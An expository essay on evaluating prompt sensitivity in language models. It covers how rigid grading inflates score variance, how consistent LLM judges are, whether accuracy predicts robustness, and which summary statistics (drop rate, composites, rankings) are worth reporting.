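A score can also drop because the grading program marks a right answer wrong. For example, a program that checks for the letter "B" may reject a response that gives the text of option B instead. A new prompt can therefore change the score by changing how the model phrases its answers, even if the model picks the same options.

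Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models with 12 prompt templates on six benchmarks. When they scored Gemma 2 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, by the probability it gave to each option, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When they had another language model compare its written answers with the right ones, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points for the second method, which is impossible with so small a standard deviation over 12 templates and is probably a misprint for 1.7.) The templates also ranked four open models more consistently under the second method, with the average rank correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

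The improvement was smaller on GPQA, where the correlation for the same four models rose from 0.15 to only 0.50. On MATH, where a program already recognised equivalent forms of an answer, the two methods gave almost the same result. The problem therefore seems to be rigid scoring, not automatic scoring in general.

Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artefact of evaluation. Their results support this better for average accuracy than for individual questions. When people graded a sample of the answers, correctness was the same under all 12 templates for 73% of questions, and for only 52% on GPQA. The template therefore affected whether the model was right on more than a quarter of the questions, but the gains and losses mostly cancelled out in the averages.

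A language model used as a judge can add some sensitivity of its own. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two judges compared pairs of responses under two equivalent sets of instructions. One judge preferred the same response under both sets on eight of ten questions, and the other did so on seven. Ten questions are too few to estimate how often judges change their preference, and choosing between two responses is harder than checking an answer against a known solution. Hua and colleagues got nearly the same results with a different judge. A team can test for this problem with little effort by regrading its stored answers with another method. If the drop in score shrinks, part of it came from the grader.

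### The case for one number

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) give the strongest defence of a single number in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*. They gave nine open models 100 examples from each of six datasets, each in 24 versions that differed in wording, worked examples, temperature or random noise. They counted a model as robust on an example if it gave the same answer all 24 times. Average performance accounted for 92.4% of the variation in robustness, and they conclude that measuring robustness separately may deserve less emphasis.

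The datasets ranged from film reviews, which were easy for every model, to graduate-level science, so robustness and accuracy were almost bound to rise together across them. But a team usually has to choose between models on one task, where accuracy is a weaker guide to robustness. On BoolQ, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were one point apart in accuracy, but the larger model was robust on 78% of examples and the smaller on 56%. With 100 examples each, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

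Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also argue that robustness isn't a by-product of high success rates, because the models were far more consistent than chance predicts. Models with 95% to 97% accuracy on film reviews gave the same answer every time on 81% to 94% of the reviews, while chance predicts 33% to 54%. But their chance figure assumes that every question is equally hard. As with relative consistency, a mix of easy and hard questions alone raises agreement above that figure.

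Their result still supports using accuracy as a first filter. A model that scores 60% on a task is unlikely to be dependable on it, whatever its drop rate. One number is also enough to track progress on a fixed test with a fixed scoring method, because most of its distortions stay roughly constant. Anyone choosing a model also has to reduce the evidence to a single decision.

Two or three numbers often serve that decision better. *CreditAudit* (2026) reports each model's average score with a letter grade for stability, based on how much the score varies when the instructions change. Models with similar averages often had different grades. But the grades are quartiles of the models tested, with cut-offs at 1.30, 1.57 and 2.04 points, so a difference of a few hundredths of a point can change a grade, as can adding more stable models to the comparison. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026)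 recommends reporting three kinds of accuracy: the share of questions a model gets right in every wording, its average over wordings, and the share it gets right in at least one. The gap between the first and the last shows how much depends on phrasing. Testers should use the same number of wordings for every model, since extra wordings can only lower the first figure and raise the last.

### Which summaries to keep

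A summary does little harm if readers can take it apart and recalculate it for their own purposes. The table applies that standard.

| Summary | What to publish with it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Performance drop rate | Accuracy before and after, on the whole test | Keep, but don't average it over single questions |
| Cohen's h | Number of results that improved and worsened | Optional, since the counts are clearer |
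| Weighted composite | Every component, and the weights at which the order reverses | Keep only for a decision with known costs |
| Average over alterations | The result and number of questions for each alteration | Keep |
| Largest drop | All the drops, the number of samples, and the worst one measured again on new samples | Keep as a warning |
| Ranking | Scores with margins of error | Keep where the gaps exceed the margins |
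| "Robust" or "spurious" label | The accuracies behind it | Drop, and use the accuracies |

Some summaries are better than others, even when their components are published. The drop rate and the average are useful because readers can see at once what went into them. A composite score that reverses its ranking of two methods when a weight changes from 0.8 to 0.79 adds nothing to its components. It would be better to report that one method preserved meaning slightly better while the other changed fewer words.
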